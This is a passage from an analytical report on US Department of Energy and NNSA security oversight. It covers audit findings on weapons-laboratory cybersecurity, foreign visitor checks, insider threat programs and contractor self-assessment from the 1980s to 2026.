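GAO again blamed an incomplete security program, but this time it also blamed the way Los Alamos divided responsibility. Each operating division secured its own computers, and the central cybersecurity group had no authority to enforce the laboratory's rules. Federal supervision was also limited, with the equivalent of only two full-time employees at NNSA's site office overseeing the laboratory's cybersecurity. NNSA officials wanted four, but the site office manager thought two were enough.

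Los Alamos again complained about funding. It had spent about $433 million on the classified network from fiscal 2001 to 2008, with 74 percent going to supercomputing and 10 percent to the core security program. For fiscal 2008 it requested $27 million for cybersecurity on both networks and received $18 million, a much larger shortfall than for the unclassified network alone. The laboratory said underfunding would limit its ability to manage patches and introduce two-factor login. NNSA said it had allocated the available money according to risk, although DOE's oversight office had found in 2007 that NNSA lacked a formal method for doing so.

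NNSA generally agreed with GAO's findings but wanted the report to reflect the laboratory's improvements. GAO declined because it had not tested them. At NNSA's request, GAO added a recommendation to check, 12 months after the laboratory carried out the Secretary's order, whether the improvements were lasting. Laboratory officials said the order had given them a solid foundation. GAO was less confident, partly because the financial penalties attached to the order would end once the contractor complied.

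### The Inspector General's recent tests

Federal law requires the Inspector General to evaluate DOE's unclassified cybersecurity every year. An early report in the series, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Unclassified Cyber Security Program*, refers to an evaluation from September 2004, so the series is at least two decades old.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (August 2025) evaluated 29 locations for fiscal 2024. The locations belonged to NNSA, the science and cleanup programs, and headquarters offices. Evaluators scanned systems for vulnerabilities, tested controls and checked earlier repairs. The Inspector General withheld the site names because the findings were sensitive, so readers cannot tell which results, if any, came from a weapons laboratory.

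Nine locations had many devices with missing patches or software that its maker no longer supported. At one, testers found more than 120 critical- and high-risk vulnerabilities from unsupported software on 58 of 62 workstations. Four locations had firewall rules that allowed too much traffic, and four had not properly controlled the accounts of privileged users, such as system administrators. One site had given ten ordinary users accounts that let them change an application. Another had nine multifunction devices with default login details. It also had file shares that let anonymous visitors open directories of sensitive information.

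The evaluation also includes the accounting firm KPMG's ratings of six sites on a five-level scale. OMB counts level 4 or higher as effective. The table shows how many sites reached that level on some of the measures.

| Measure | Effective sites, out of six |
|---|---|
| Strong multi-factor login for privileged users | 5 |
| Strong multi-factor login for other users | 4 |
| Accurate inventory of information systems | 4 |
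| Finding and fixing software flaws | 2 |
| Secure configuration settings | 2 |
| Encryption and related protection of sensitive data | 2 |
| Screening people before giving them access | 1 |
| Control of privileged accounts | 0 |
| Preventing the theft of data over the network | 0 |

A score below level 4 does not always mean that a control failed. Level 3 means that a site applies its procedures consistently but does not measure how well they work. Three of the six sites reached that level on each of the last two measures. These ratings depend partly on written procedures, so they are weaker evidence of exposure than the scans.

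### Weaknesses that stayed open

Besides 44 earlier recommendations still open, the Inspector General made 79 new ones in fiscal 2024. DOE closed three of these by the end of the year, leaving 120 open. Managers at two sites rejected four of the new recommendations, but the Inspector General kept all four because the test results supported them.

DOE had done better the year before, when it failed to fully address 30 percent of 73 earlier recommendations, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2024). In the next evaluation, the unresolved share was 70 percent. Three sites had asked the Inspector General not to retest their old findings that year because they had not finished the repairs, so those findings were not open merely for lack of a retest.

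At one location, testers in fiscal 2023 found more than 510 vulnerabilities from missing patches and updates on 10 of 15 servers. A year later they found 660 on 17 of 18. The average for each affected server fell from about 51 to 39, but a larger share of the servers had the problem. Part of the increase in the total may come from the three additional servers and from patches released since the first test. Even so, the site had not corrected the underlying failure to install updates.

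The number of recommendations is a poor measure of the department's overall security. The total rose from 65 in fiscal 2023 to 123 in fiscal 2024, but it includes recommendations from other Inspector General reports and those carried over from earlier years. The Inspector General listed no recommendations on supply-chain risk for fiscal 2022 to 2024, although KPMG gave three of the six sites the lowest rating for making sure outside providers met security requirements.

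### What recurs between 2000 and 2024

The table compares the weaknesses by type.

| Type | Civilian laboratories, 2000 | Los Alamos unclassified, 2008 | Los Alamos classified, 2009 | DOE unclassified sites, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Weak or missing passwords | Simple passwords as a way around strong login | Insecure password management | Default login details |
| Access rights | Poorly protected files | Wide access for foreign nationals | More access than users needed | Excessive privileges |
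| Encryption | Passwords sent unencrypted | Unencrypted management of equipment | Policy not always followed | A critical system with unencrypted stored data |
| Patching | Known web server flaws left open | Missing critical patch | Certain vulnerabilities not dealt with | Missing patches at many sites |
| Configuration | Too few limits on incoming traffic | Central rules for Windows only | Unnecessary services | Default settings and loose firewall rules |
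| Monitoring | Heavy reliance on intrusion detection | Incomplete scans | Incomplete logs | Logging gaps at three sites |

All six types of weakness recur, but the tests covered different sites and used different methods, so they can't show that any one laboratory had the same weakness for 24 years. The two Los Alamos audits examined separate networks a year apart, so the second was not a retest of the first.

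Missing patches are the least surprising problem, because vendors keep releasing them and any large network will lack some on a given day. A large backlog of serious flaws is harder to excuse, as are default passwords, which a site can change before it connects a device.

Login security has probably improved the most. In 2000, many laboratory systems sent passwords across the network unencrypted. By 2024, five of the six rated sites had effective multi-factor login for the users with the most power over their systems, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Multi-factor login does not stop legitimate users from misusing excessive access, however, and none of the six sites effectively controlled privileged accounts.

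The testers also repeatedly found weaknesses that the sites' own checks had missed. Los Alamos's scans left out databases on the unclassified network in 2008 and were not comprehensive on the classified network in 2009. In fiscal 2024, one site had accidentally left a range of network addresses out of its scans, which partly explains why default settings remained there. A contractor can therefore honestly report that its scans found no problems when its network still has serious flaws.

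### Recurring causes and the 2026 governance audit

Auditors have repeatedly traced these weaknesses to divided authority. At Los Alamos in 2009, the central cybersecurity group could not make the divisions follow its rules. In the fiscal 2024 tests, the Inspector General found a location where two organizations each thought the other was responsible for fixing vulnerabilities, so workstations went without patches. At another location, the cybersecurity team could not disable the accounts of privileged users who had missed their training. The Inspector General also said that DOE's decentralized structure limits the chief information officer's ability to manage security across the department.

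Outdated rules are another recurring cause. DOE's oversight office had found that Los Alamos based its unclassified security policies on obsolete directives. In fiscal 2024, 82 of 101 systems at four sites still operated under a version of NIST's security controls that the agency had withdrawn in September 2021. At least 57 of the 82 handled controlled unclassified information. Site officials blamed limited resources and other priorities.

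Contracts may be part of the reason. KPMG audited DOE's department-wide governance of cybersecurity and information technology and identified eight areas for improvement. It found outdated contracts, policies or requirements, including standard terms for prime contractors and subcontractors. DOE also lacked a complete inventory of its information systems and had not fully implemented a program for monitoring risk. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) gives only the highlights of the audit because the full version contains controlled information.

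KPMG examined management practices but did not test whether anyone could break into a network, so its findings are more like GAO's 2022 document scores than the scan results. The highlights do not identify the outdated contracts or the sites they cover. DOE accepted all 11 of KPMG's recommendations and said it planned to carry them out.

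## Reviews of security breaches, insider threats and foreign visitors

Several of the weaknesses found in the network tests would most help someone who already had authorized access to the system. GAO has studied that danger in reviews of foreign visitors, security failures at the weapons sites, and DOE's program against insider threats, meaning harm by people with authorized access. DOE repeatedly started to fix problems after a failure or a critical report, then did not finish the work or keep it up. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), the insider threat program still fell short of seven of 26 federal minimum standards more than eight years after DOE created it. DOE has since rewritten the program's rules.

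### Foreign visitors to the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories also do unclassified research, and in the 1990s thousands of foreign scientists visited them each year. DOE encouraged the visits because it benefited from other countries' science and saved on research costs. Counterintelligence officials worried that even a short visit could help someone identify information worth stealing, and that a long collaboration could create personal ties that a foreign government might exploit.

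In 1988, GAO's *Foreign Visitor Controls* reported major weaknesses in DOE's controls on foreign visitors. About 10 percent of 637 visitors had ties to suspect organizations, and DOE had not requested background data on them. DOE officials acknowledged the problem and said they were improving their procedures.

Nine years later, GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997) examined visits to the three laboratories between 1994 and 1996. To check a visitor's background, DOE asked agencies such as the CIA and FBI whether their files held damaging information, for example suspected ties to a foreign intelligence service. DOE's order required a check on anyone who would stay more than 30 days and came from a "sensitive" country, meaning one DOE considered a security or proliferation risk. For shorter visits, the laboratories had to submit the names, and DOE's counterintelligence staff decided whom to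 check.

In 1994 DOE let Los Alamos and Sandia skip most checks on foreign visitors. The two laboratories had to request checks only on visitors who would enter a security area or discuss a sensitive subject. Officials said the paperwork was costly and backlogs had led to canceled visits. Livermore did not ask for the exception.

| Laboratory | Share of visits checked | Checks obtained, out of all visits from sensitive countries, 1994–1996 |
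|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 of 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 of 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 of 1,156 |

DOE ran background checks on 39 percent of Chinese visitors to Livermore but only 2 percent at Los Alamos and 1 percent at Sandia. GAO documented 13 cases in which people with suspected foreign intelligence connections entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a check. GAO could not confirm that any of these people had compromised US security. DOE rarely refused a visit because of a bad result, but it might require an escort or restrict which buildings the visitor could enter, so by skipping the checks it mainly lost the chance to take these precautions.

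About 4 percent of the checks DOE obtained turned up damaging information. If the same rate held for the roughly 4,600 visits without a check, about 180 would have involved someone with a questionable record. This is only a rough estimate, because DOE did not choose whom to check at random and already had current results on file for some Livermore visitors.

DOE also did not know about every visit that involved a sensitive subject. The laboratories identified 72 such visits over the three years. GAO examined more than 150 others and found some that may have involved sensitive subjects, including the detection of nuclear tests and computer codes that can model what happens inside an exploding weapon. DOE had no clear criteria for deciding which subjects were sensitive, and no independent expert reviewed the laboratories' decisions.

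Most foreign visitors went to areas with lighter controls than those for classified work, and some could enter buildings there unescorted at any hour. At one laboratory, staff left boxes marked "sensitive materials" in a hallway that visitors used. Another laboratory sent 11 foreign nationals a newsletter that contained classified information.

DOE agreed with all of GAO's recommendations but thought that GAO overstated the value of background checks. DOE had a point, since a check reveals only what intelligence agencies already know. GAO replied that checks were one factor among several and that it was only asking DOE to follow its own order. In October 1998, GAO told a House subcommittee that the controls were still ineffective and that the problems it had cited in 1988 essentially persisted (GAO, *Department of Energy*, 1998).

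### The 1999 espionage scandal and its causes

In 1999 it emerged that foreign governments had obtained nuclear weapon designs and other classified information. On July 14 of that year, DOE issued a notice requiring background checks on all visitors who were citizens of sensitive countries or worked for their governments or institutions. GAO eventually closed all five of its 1997 recommendations as implemented.

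GAO closed some of these recommendations partly on the basis of plans. It had asked DOE to assess the security of the areas most open to visitors, and it accepted the notice along with officials' statements that they planned such an assessment. GAO had also asked for independent experts to review the subjects of visits. The closure note describes an updated list of sensitive subjects but does not mention the experts.

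GAO testified to Congress in April 1999 that it had repeatedly cited weaknesses in DOE's security over the previous 20 years (*Department of Energy*, 1999). In July it traced the problems to long-standing weaknesses in DOE's organization and management. GAO had described some of these weaknesses in the early 1990s in *Nuclear Security*, a review of the weapons facilities. It found that DOE's computer systems for tracking security deficiencies were unreliable, that DOE staff were sometimes slow to review contractors' plans for fixing the deficiencies, and that some field offices did not adequately verify the repairs.

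GAO noted in March 2000 that DOE had responded to the scandal by appointing a "Security Czar", having its security oversight office report directly to the Secretary, and strengthening computer security and counterintelligence. Congress went further and created NNSA. DOE also had to settle detailed questions about access.

*Nuclear Security*, a 2001 GAO review, examined the vaults and computer systems that held the most sensitive classified information at Los Alamos and Sandia. Both laboratories had put DOE's access controls in place. Under the "need to know" rule, people with a clearance may see only the secrets their work requires, but DOE's requirements for documenting that need were so vague that managers could interpret them very differently. An insider could therefore have more access than the job required even if the laboratory followed the rules.

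### Los Alamos, Livermore and Y-12

GAO reviewed Los Alamos again in June 2008, after a subcontractor's employee had taken classified material from the site. The laboratory was working on more than two dozen initiatives, mainly to reduce, consolidate and better protect its classified material. According to Aloise's 2012 summary of the review for Congress, the laboratory still kept some classified weapon parts in unapproved containers and had no reliable process for making sure that staff finished correcting security deficiencies.

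GAO doubted that the improvements would last because Los Alamos had no long-term strategy for sustaining them. The laboratory was addressing problems that reviewers had already identified, which it could do without getting better at finding new ones.

Guards at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory performed poorly in a security exercise in 2008. GAO's review, published in March 2009, found numerous and wide-ranging deficiencies, particularly in the guard force's ability to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium and in the laboratory's control of classified material. The laboratory's alarms, sensors and security planning also needed improvement.

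GAO attributed the deficiencies partly to the contractor's weak self-assessments and partly to weak supervision by NNSA's site office. A DOE official told the auditors that both the self-assessment and supervision programs were "broken" and missed even the "low-hanging fruit". The laboratory took corrective action, but GAO said NNSA would have to supervise it better to make sure the improvements were complete and lasted.

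The best-known breach came in July 2012, when three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 and reached the outside of the building where the plant stores highly enriched uranium. Five months earlier, Aloise had warned Congress that NNSA had trouble sustaining security improvements. GAO reviewed NNSA's security program after the intrusion and recommended in 2014 that the agency establish a clear vision and path forward for the program. Los Alamos had lacked a similar long-term plan in 2008.

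### Whether security improves and then declines

Control of foreign visitors is the clearest case of improvement and decline. DOE promised better procedures in 1988, then exempted two of the three laboratories from most background checks in 1994. It tightened the rules in 1999, but its Inspector General later found more lapses. In a Defense Daily article published while Samuel Bodman was energy secretary (2005 to 2009), George Lobsenz described two of the Inspector General's reports, which found that some laboratory officials had not verified visitors' passports and visas, or had not ensured that counterintelligence staff reviewed visitors before giving them access to sensitive systems.

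At one laboratory, 14 of the 27 foreign nationals in the sample no longer needed access to the site. In the month after his assignment ended, one visitor used a badge that still worked to enter a laboratory twice after normal hours. His background check had expired four months earlier. The Inspector General acknowledged that DOE had improved since his previous review. The rules were stricter than in 1994, but staff did not always apply them.

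The evidence for the individual sites is weaker. Los Alamos temporarily shut down some facilities in 2004 after safety and security problems, and GAO was examining new security failures there in 2008. But GAO did not measure the laboratory's security at regular intervals, so it is hard to tell whether security improved and then worsened or was poor throughout. GAO's doubts about the Los Alamos and Livermore repairs were predictions, and its 2012 summary includes no later measurements to test them. Reviews done after a breach also cover a site at one of its worst moments, which can make the years before and after look better than they were.

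Changes in federal supervision may explain some of the decline. In March 2010, the Deputy Secretary of Energy announced a reform to let contractors tailor their safety and security programs "without excessive federal oversight". The department was easing supervision a year after GAO had asked for better oversight at Livermore. The Y-12 intrusion happened 28 months after the announcement, but the timing does not establish that the reform weakened the plant's defenses.

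### The insider threat program in 2023

Fences and background checks do little against someone who becomes hostile or careless after passing the check. In 2011, after a US Army intelligence analyst disclosed classified information, the President ordered agencies to set up programs to detect such people. DOE created its program in 2014 and covered more than the President had required, including threats to staff, buildings and nuclear material. The program was meant to connect existing safeguards, such as security clearances, computer monitoring and personnel records, so that someone could combine warning signs from different offices.

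In 2022, DOE had more than 13,000 federal employees, and its contractors employed over 120,000 people. In 2017, the latest year for which GAO had figures, DOE recorded about 250 unclassified security incidents involving insiders and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. A few were malicious, including one in which a person took nearly $500,000 in bribes for official acts and went to prison for 18 months.

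GAO judged DOE's insider threat program against 26 minimum standards from the National Insider Threat Task Force, an interagency body under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. GAO relied on assessments by outside reviewers and checked them against documents and interviews at all eight weapons sites. The program still did not meet seven of the standards.

| Minimum standard | What DOE lacked |
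|---|---|
| Train all cleared employees when they start and every year | DOE's order did not require yearly training, and practice varied by site |
| Verify that they completed the training | Contractors did not have to use DOE's tracking system |
| Review the program for compliance with policy and law | No formal arrangement for independent reviews |
| Monitor user activity on all classified networks | Monitoring did not cover every network |
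| Give program staff a way to obtain sensitive records | No procedures for requesting, for example, law enforcement files |
| Train program staff in privacy and civil liberties law | Only informal training, which varied by site |
| Report to the Secretary every year | No report since the one for 2017 |

The monitoring gap matters most for theft. Monitoring software records computer activity and flags unusual behavior, so an insider who copies secrets on an unmonitored machine is less likely to attract attention. DOE had not counted its stand-alone classified networks, so it did not know how large the gap was. Officials said they could still respond if they learned of a problem by other means.

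#### Two offices in charge

GAO put much of the blame on how DOE split the program between two offices. The senior official responsible for the program worked in the security office, while the Analysis and Referral Center, which collects and assesses reports of possible threats, belonged to the counterintelligence office. The counterintelligence office funded and staffed the center and reported separately to the Secretary. The center operated largely without the senior official's oversight.

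Counterintelligence officials told GAO that the program did not need information from their investigations. They had a legitimate reason to limit access, since sharing the information more widely could expose an investigation. But DOE's Inspector General found in March 2023 that the senior official responsible for the program could not see the cases the center had referred for action, and that the two offices did not consistently share information about threats. The official could hardly correct the program without knowing which cases it handled.

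The split also affected funding. A counterintelligence official said that to monitor both classified and unclassified networks over five years, the center needed $50 million for software and hardware and $5 million for 20 more analysts. The senior official had not argued for the funds because the center's budget belonged to the other office. The security office's part of the program had averaged $3 million a year, and DOE had twice asked Congress to cut it.

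Outside reviewers had advised DOE since 2015 to place the program in a separate office with a direct line to the Secretary. In February 2023, the Secretary kept the senior official in the security office but raised the position one level. She also directed the official to combine DOE's safeguards into a single approach to managing insider risk. GAO considered the promotion a first step that did not resolve the split.

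#### What contractors had to do

Each weapons site had a Local Insider Threat Working Group, made up mainly of contractor employees. DOE's 2014 order required contractors to provide data and other support to the program "as detailed in their contracts", but did not specify which data, when or to whom. More detailed guidance was voluntary, and Sandia's contract did not include the order.

The chair of one working group told GAO that the group's site reported nothing directly to the Analysis and Referral Center. Another chair said the center's record system accepted only counterintelligence information, so that chair's site stored other warning signs, such as personnel problems, in separate local systems. This defeated much of the program's purpose, because a disciplinary record and an odd pattern of computer use may each seem minor until someone sees them together.

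The working groups also had no funds of their own. One called the program an "unfunded mandate", although some chairs said they had enough money. The Inspector General found that contractors withheld information from the center because they feared losing their contracts. The program relies on contractors to report their own employees, so it needs to protect them from being penalized for doing so.

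#### Advice that DOE did not follow

GAO counted about 50 findings and recommendations from four independent reviewers since 2015. DOE kept no list of them and did not formally track its responses. NASA, which DOE had hired as one of the reviewers, reported in 2021 that 16 of the 18 risks and challenges it had identified in 2015 remained unresolved. NASA then withdrew early from a second agreement to help, citing DOE's lack of response.

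Program officials had earlier told NASA that documentation was unnecessary because their staff already knew what to do, and that more of it could increase accountability. By 2019 the program had completed 10 of the 55 tasks in DOE's own strategic plan, and officials then stopped tracking them. A senior security official halted work on a successor plan in 2021.

DOE agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and GAO gave two of them priority status the day after it published the report.

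### The revised insider threat order

DOE issued a revised order, 470.5A, in December 2024. In its April 2025 letter to the Secretary, GAO described the order as progress on its priority recommendations. By May 2026, GAO had closed five of the seven recommendations, four because of the new order and the fifth because DOE had resumed annual reporting.

The order moves the Analysis and Referral Center into the insider threat program and has it report to the senior official, in coordination with DOE's intelligence director. It replaces the local working groups' four vague responsibilities with 14 detailed ones, including when to pass information to the center. Two attachments set out baseline requirements for contractors and guidelines for reporting. These changes address GAO's main criticisms.

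These are still changes to the rules. The 2014 order had also put the senior official in charge of the whole program, yet the center acted independently of that official. The closure notes in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023) and its later updates do not report whether the senior official now receives the center's referrals or how many of the eight sites' contracts include the new order. GAO also closed its recommendation that DOE identify the resources that support the program, because the new order requires DOE's offices to do so.

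The notes do not give an update on each of the seven unmet standards. The resumed annual reports address one of them, but GAO did not say whether DOE now monitors every classified network or trains all cleared staff each year.

GAO considers the other two recommendations partially addressed. The first is that DOE track its response to outside reviewers' findings. In March 2026, DOE had a written strategy for recommendations from GAO and the Inspector General, and planned another system, updated quarterly, to cover those from all reviewers. The second is that DOE determine what staff, money and technology the program needs. GAO was still waiting to see what the senior official would recommend to the Secretary and whether additional resources would follow. Until DOE settles the program's resources, the plans for wider network monitoring have no assured funding.

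### Failures that nobody noticed

Breach reviews can explain in detail how a known failure happened, which a document audit or a network scan cannot do, but they depend on someone having noticed the failure. The Y-12 intruders wanted attention, so their breach was certain to become known. A spy who copies files has reason to leave no trace, and the theft is harder to notice because the site still has the originals.

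DOE's incident figures are also biased toward incidents that are easy to detect. Most of the insider incidents it recorded in 2017 were careless mistakes, but this is poor evidence that malicious insiders are rare, because careless people, unlike malicious ones, don't hide what they do. Gaps in monitoring make detection harder still, and a site that improves its monitoring may report more incidents even as it becomes safer.

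Two of the lapses in the Inspector General's reports went unnoticed for a long time. Officials at the laboratory with the after-hours visitor learned of his two entries only when the auditors told them, and could not explain where he had gone or why. In the other case, a person stayed on the access list for especially sensitive intelligence for about six years after leaving DOE.

GAO's information is also incomplete. For its 1997 review, the CIA refused to give it background data on visitors, and the FBI would not share information on possible espionage at the laboratories. Counterintelligence officials briefed the auditors on some espionage cases from the 1980s and 1990s, but the details remained classified. The public reports therefore omit some known breaches, as well as any the government has not detected.

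Screening for foreign connections has the same weakness outside the laboratories. In March 2023 DOE set up a center to vet applicants for research and technology funding for ties to foreign adversaries. In November 2024 the DOE Office of Inspector General reported that DOE had nevertheless announced two grants, together worth about $400 million, to entities with suspected ties to such adversaries. DOE canceled both after the Inspector General raised them. These were grant applicants, so the finding does not measure how well the weapons laboratories screen visitors. DOE learned of the two cases because another office looked at the same applicants, and the number of cases that both offices missed is unknown.

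## Reviews of contractors' self-assessment and of federal staffing

Federal officials depend heavily on contractors to find and report problems at DOE's sites. Each major contractor has a contractor assurance system, a process for checking its own work and reporting the results to the government. GAO reviewed NNSA's use of these systems in 2015 and the Office of Environmental Management's use of them in 2026. Both times it found that officials relied on the systems without a consistent way to judge whether they worked. NNSA has since rewritten its policy, but it had 236 fewer federal employees in early 2026 than in late 2024.

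### How a contractor assurance system works

In April 2002, a DOE memorandum proposed that the department spend less effort checking compliance with its orders and make more use of contractors' own management information. DOE made assurance systems a requirement in 2005. Under the current rule, Order 226.1B, contractors design their own systems but must include certain elements, such as self-assessments and a way to track problems. According to GAO's 2015 review and its 2026 review, the process works roughly as follows:

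1. The contractor describes its system in writing and asks DOE to approve it, typically 60 to 180 days after winning the contract.
2. Its staff, sometimes with outside experts, assess the work and concentrate on activities where a failure would do the most harm.
3. They log each problem and rate its significance. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, the contractor must analyze a problem at the top level, plan and carry out a fix, and follow up afterward. It can skip the follow-up for a problem one level down.
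4. The contractor tracks each fix until it closes the problem.
5. It shares the results with the federal field office, through anything from a regular presentation to a live database.
6. Federal staff decide how far to rely on those results. They can also use them in the annual evaluation that determines the contractor's fee.

For the last step, NNSA distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "transaction-based" oversight, federal staff inspect the work themselves, for example by checking whether a workshop is safe. In "systems-based" oversight, they review the contractor's information, such as its accident reports. Under NNSA's 2011 policy, a field office chose the mix based on the risk of the activity, the contractor's past performance and the "maturity" of its assurance system, meaning how far officials could trust it to find and fix problems. NNSA intended to keep directly inspecting high-risk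 work, such as nuclear safety and security, however good the contractor's system was.

### The case for relying on contractors

The main argument for contractors' self-assessment is that federal staff are too few to watch more than a small part of the work. In fiscal 2022, according to GAO, NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees and its sites had about 59,000 contractor employees, or roughly 33 for each federal employee. The contractors' employees also usually know the equipment better. In its 2008 directive on the self-assessment systems, NNSA said that self-assurance by contractors, combined with "focused Federal oversight", allowed efficient use of staff and budgets.

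At Kansas City, NNSA replaced some of DOE's requirements with industry standards and relied on the contractor's data for lower-risk activities. A 2008 DOE review credited these changes with reducing costs by nearly $14 million. But the Kansas City site makes nonnuclear parts, and the contractor there had adapted its parent company's system. Most other NNSA sites do more hazardous work, so they may not be able to cut inspections as safely.

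Good information from a contractor could also reduce the micromanagement that laboratories complain about. In a 2013 National Academies review, some researchers at NNSA sites said federal overseers had begun directing contractors' work in great detail. Such information can also help focus inspections, as when NNSA's Nevada field office used risk scores to drop those of little value and concentrate on more important ones.

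### The case against it

Contractors supply evidence that helps determine their fees and how closely the government oversees them. Officials from three NNSA headquarters offices and one field office told GAO in 2015 that contractors tended to understate their difficulties and overstate their accomplishments. Cleanup officials made a similar complaint in 2026. One contractor had given a problem a lower rating than they thought it deserved, so the problem did not get a more thorough analysis. But another contractor had rated a problem too high, which the officials considered a waste of staff time.

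In 2024, DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which inspects sites independently of the offices that run them, examined how contractors at nine sites had handled a representative sample of about 4,000 issues they had logged. It found that they had managed 25 percent inadequately. Perhaps by honest mistake, four contractors had wrongly recorded hundreds of failures to meet nuclear safety requirements as suggestions, lessons learned or optional improvements, and then acted late or not at all.

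Before the 2012 break-in at Y-12, the contractor's system accurately recorded a growing backlog of repairs to security equipment, but the contractor did not clear it. NNSA officials at the plant believed they had no grounds to intervene as long as the contractor had identified each fault and taken a temporary measure, such as sending a guard to check the area.

### GAO's 2015 review of NNSA

NNSA had also used a process called "affirmation", in which a federal team reviewed each contractor's assurance system and the field office's use of it. The teams reviewed Sandia, Nevada and Y-12 and approved all three. At Y-12, NNSA judged that every element of federal oversight and four of the five elements of the contractor's system fully met its requirements.

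After the break-in, DOE reviewers found that the field office had rated the contractor highly on security in its quarterly reports because the contractor had rated itself highly. NNSA concluded that its teams had focused on whether a system existed and not enough on whether it worked. It ended the affirmations and began a project to replace them, but never completed it.

GAO surveyed all seven field offices and visited four sites. It found that headquarters had given the offices a general framework but little guidance on applying it. Two planned chapters of the 2011 policy contained only placeholder text. Five field offices had complete procedures for judging the maturity of a contractor's system, but they used different processes and scales. One office had no such procedure because it let its contractor make that judgment.

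Three of the seven offices said they relied significantly on contractors' systems for security, although NNSA intended to inspect high-risk security work directly. The survey asked about security as a whole, so these offices may still have inspected the highest-risk parts themselves.

Field staff trusted the contractors' information more than headquarters officials did because, they said, they could watch the work and verify the reports. That is a good reason for confidence, but only while an office has enough staff to do this. At headquarters, the source of the evidence could be hard to trace. A DOE official who had once made the final decisions on contractors' fees told GAO that when he asked where the supporting information came from, the people recommending the fees could not easily say.

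GAO made five recommendations and has since closed all of them as implemented. The table draws on GAO's closure notes.

| What GAO asked NNSA to do | What GAO accepted |
|---|---|
| Write full guidance on using the systems for oversight | A policy that NNSA revised in 2016, 2019 and December 2024 |
| Make field office procedures consistent with it | Updated procedures, which the offices had generally adopted by October 2019 |
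| Restart reviews of the field offices' oversight | A directive that includes peer reviews, three of which NNSA had completed by April 2018 |
| Explain how to use the systems in annual evaluations | A revised directive, a new evaluation policy and guidance for 2020 |
| Assess whether NNSA had enough qualified staff | Two staffing studies, and staffing plans still under review in 2019 |

The peer reviews are the best evidence of a change in practice, because officials examined how field offices actually worked. They covered Nevada, Livermore, and the office that then oversaw both Y-12 and Pantex. Even so, GAO said only that the new requirements "may result" in better oversight if the offices followed them. The December 2024 policy explained how to assess risk, maturity and past performance, more than nine years after GAO had asked for that guidance. GAO has not published a new survey of how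 the field offices apply the policy.

### The 2026 review of cleanup contractors

GAO's August 2026 review examines the Office of Environmental Management, not NNSA, and mainly concerns safety and quality of work. GAO did not test computer security. It chose three contracts and does not claim that they represent the rest. The Los Alamos contract is for cleaning up old waste, and a different company runs the weapons laboratory.

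The review is still relevant to the weapons sites because DOE's order on assurance systems also applies to NNSA. The order requires officials to judge whether a system is effective but does not define "effective" or give measurable criteria. The latest available judgments from the field offices covered 2021 and 2022.

| Site | Contract value | Field office's verdict | Evidence that raised doubts |
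|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | $10 billion | Effective | Contractor improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of 33 sampled serious problems |
| Idaho | $6.4 billion | Effective | 15 radiological events in eight months put workers at risk of overexposure |
| Los Alamos cleanup | $2.1 billion | None given | Breakdown in staff training and qualification stopped some work for 90 days |

The Hanford figure comes from the contractor's own review. A dishonest contractor could have hidden the result, so the review counts in favor of self-assessment. It also showed that records marked "closed" were unreliable for nearly 40 percent of the serious problems in that sample.

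At Idaho, most of the radiological events happened during routine work, for example because workers didn't wear dosimeters, which measure radiation exposure. An Idaho official said the case showed how an assurance system could expose a bad trend. GAO pointed out that the problem had recurred 15 times before anyone identified the trend. Without a definition of "effective", the case could be read as evidence either that the system was effective or that it wasn't.

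The Los Alamos cleanup contractor reviewed its own system for logging problems in 2023 and found that staff were reluctant to use it and that managers pressed them to give problems low ratings. Many employees thought the system got in the way of the work. In its fee documents for the same year, the field office listed improved participation in the system as one of the contractor's strengths.

#### What headquarters knew

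Headquarters did not collect information directly from contractors' systems. It tracked 64 issues across the cleanup program in 2024 and 2025, while one Hanford contractor identified 2,734 in fiscal 2024 alone. Headquarters does not need to follow every small fault, but its officials also did not know about the 15 events at Idaho, which field officials said they had included in a quarterly report to headquarters.

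Headquarters was also supposed to assess the field offices regularly. It wrote no assessment schedules from 2020 to 2023 and did not carry out the schedules it wrote from 2024 on. Officials said they had instead sent staff to help field offices that lacked people or expertise.

#### Consequences and expectations

Little of a contractor's fee depended on the quality of its assurance system. At Los Alamos, the system counted toward a management category worth about $278,000 in fiscal 2022, while the contractor received roughly $219 million in an average year. GAO found no evidence at Los Alamos or Idaho that a weak system had ever reduced the contractor's fee, and Hanford's contracting officer could not recall lowering a rating because of one. Some officials worried that numerical targets would create bad incentives. For instance, a target for the number of self-assessments might encourage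 many superficial ones.

Contractors and DOE personnel both want clearer rules. The Energy Facility Contractors Group, a contractors' association, surveyed both groups in March 2026. Of the 37 contractor personnel who replied, 62 percent called their systems "effective", while 67 percent of the 24 DOE respondents chose "somewhat effective". With so few replies, the survey is weak evidence about the department as a whole.

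DOE had known about the missing definition since at least 2022, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, reported that the department lacked consistent criteria for judging the systems. DOE agreed to develop criteria, but in January 2026 cleanup headquarters officials told GAO they knew of no concrete action to do so.

GAO recommended that the cleanup office define effectiveness and set measurable criteria, decide how it will use the information from the systems, carry out its assessments of field offices, and write expectations and consequences into contracts. DOE agreed to all four, with completion dates through 2028, according to ExecutiveGov.

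### Fewer independent reviews of construction

DOE is also giving contractors more authority over construction. Federal officials normally approve a large project at several "critical decision" points, such as when they fix its budget and when work begins. Outside experts review the design, cost and schedule along the way. In March 2025, the Secretary of Energy ordered two changes, which GAO examined in July 2026:

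- Offices may delegate approval of projects that cost up to $300 million. The limit had been $50 million.
- Projects between $300 million and $1 billion need independent reviews only at specific decision points.

Officials interpret the order as also exempting projects below $300 million from many of the reviews. Together the changes could affect 66 of the 80 active projects at contractor-run laboratories and weapons sites. In March 2026, DOE's formal revision of its project rules was on hold, but some offices had already acted.

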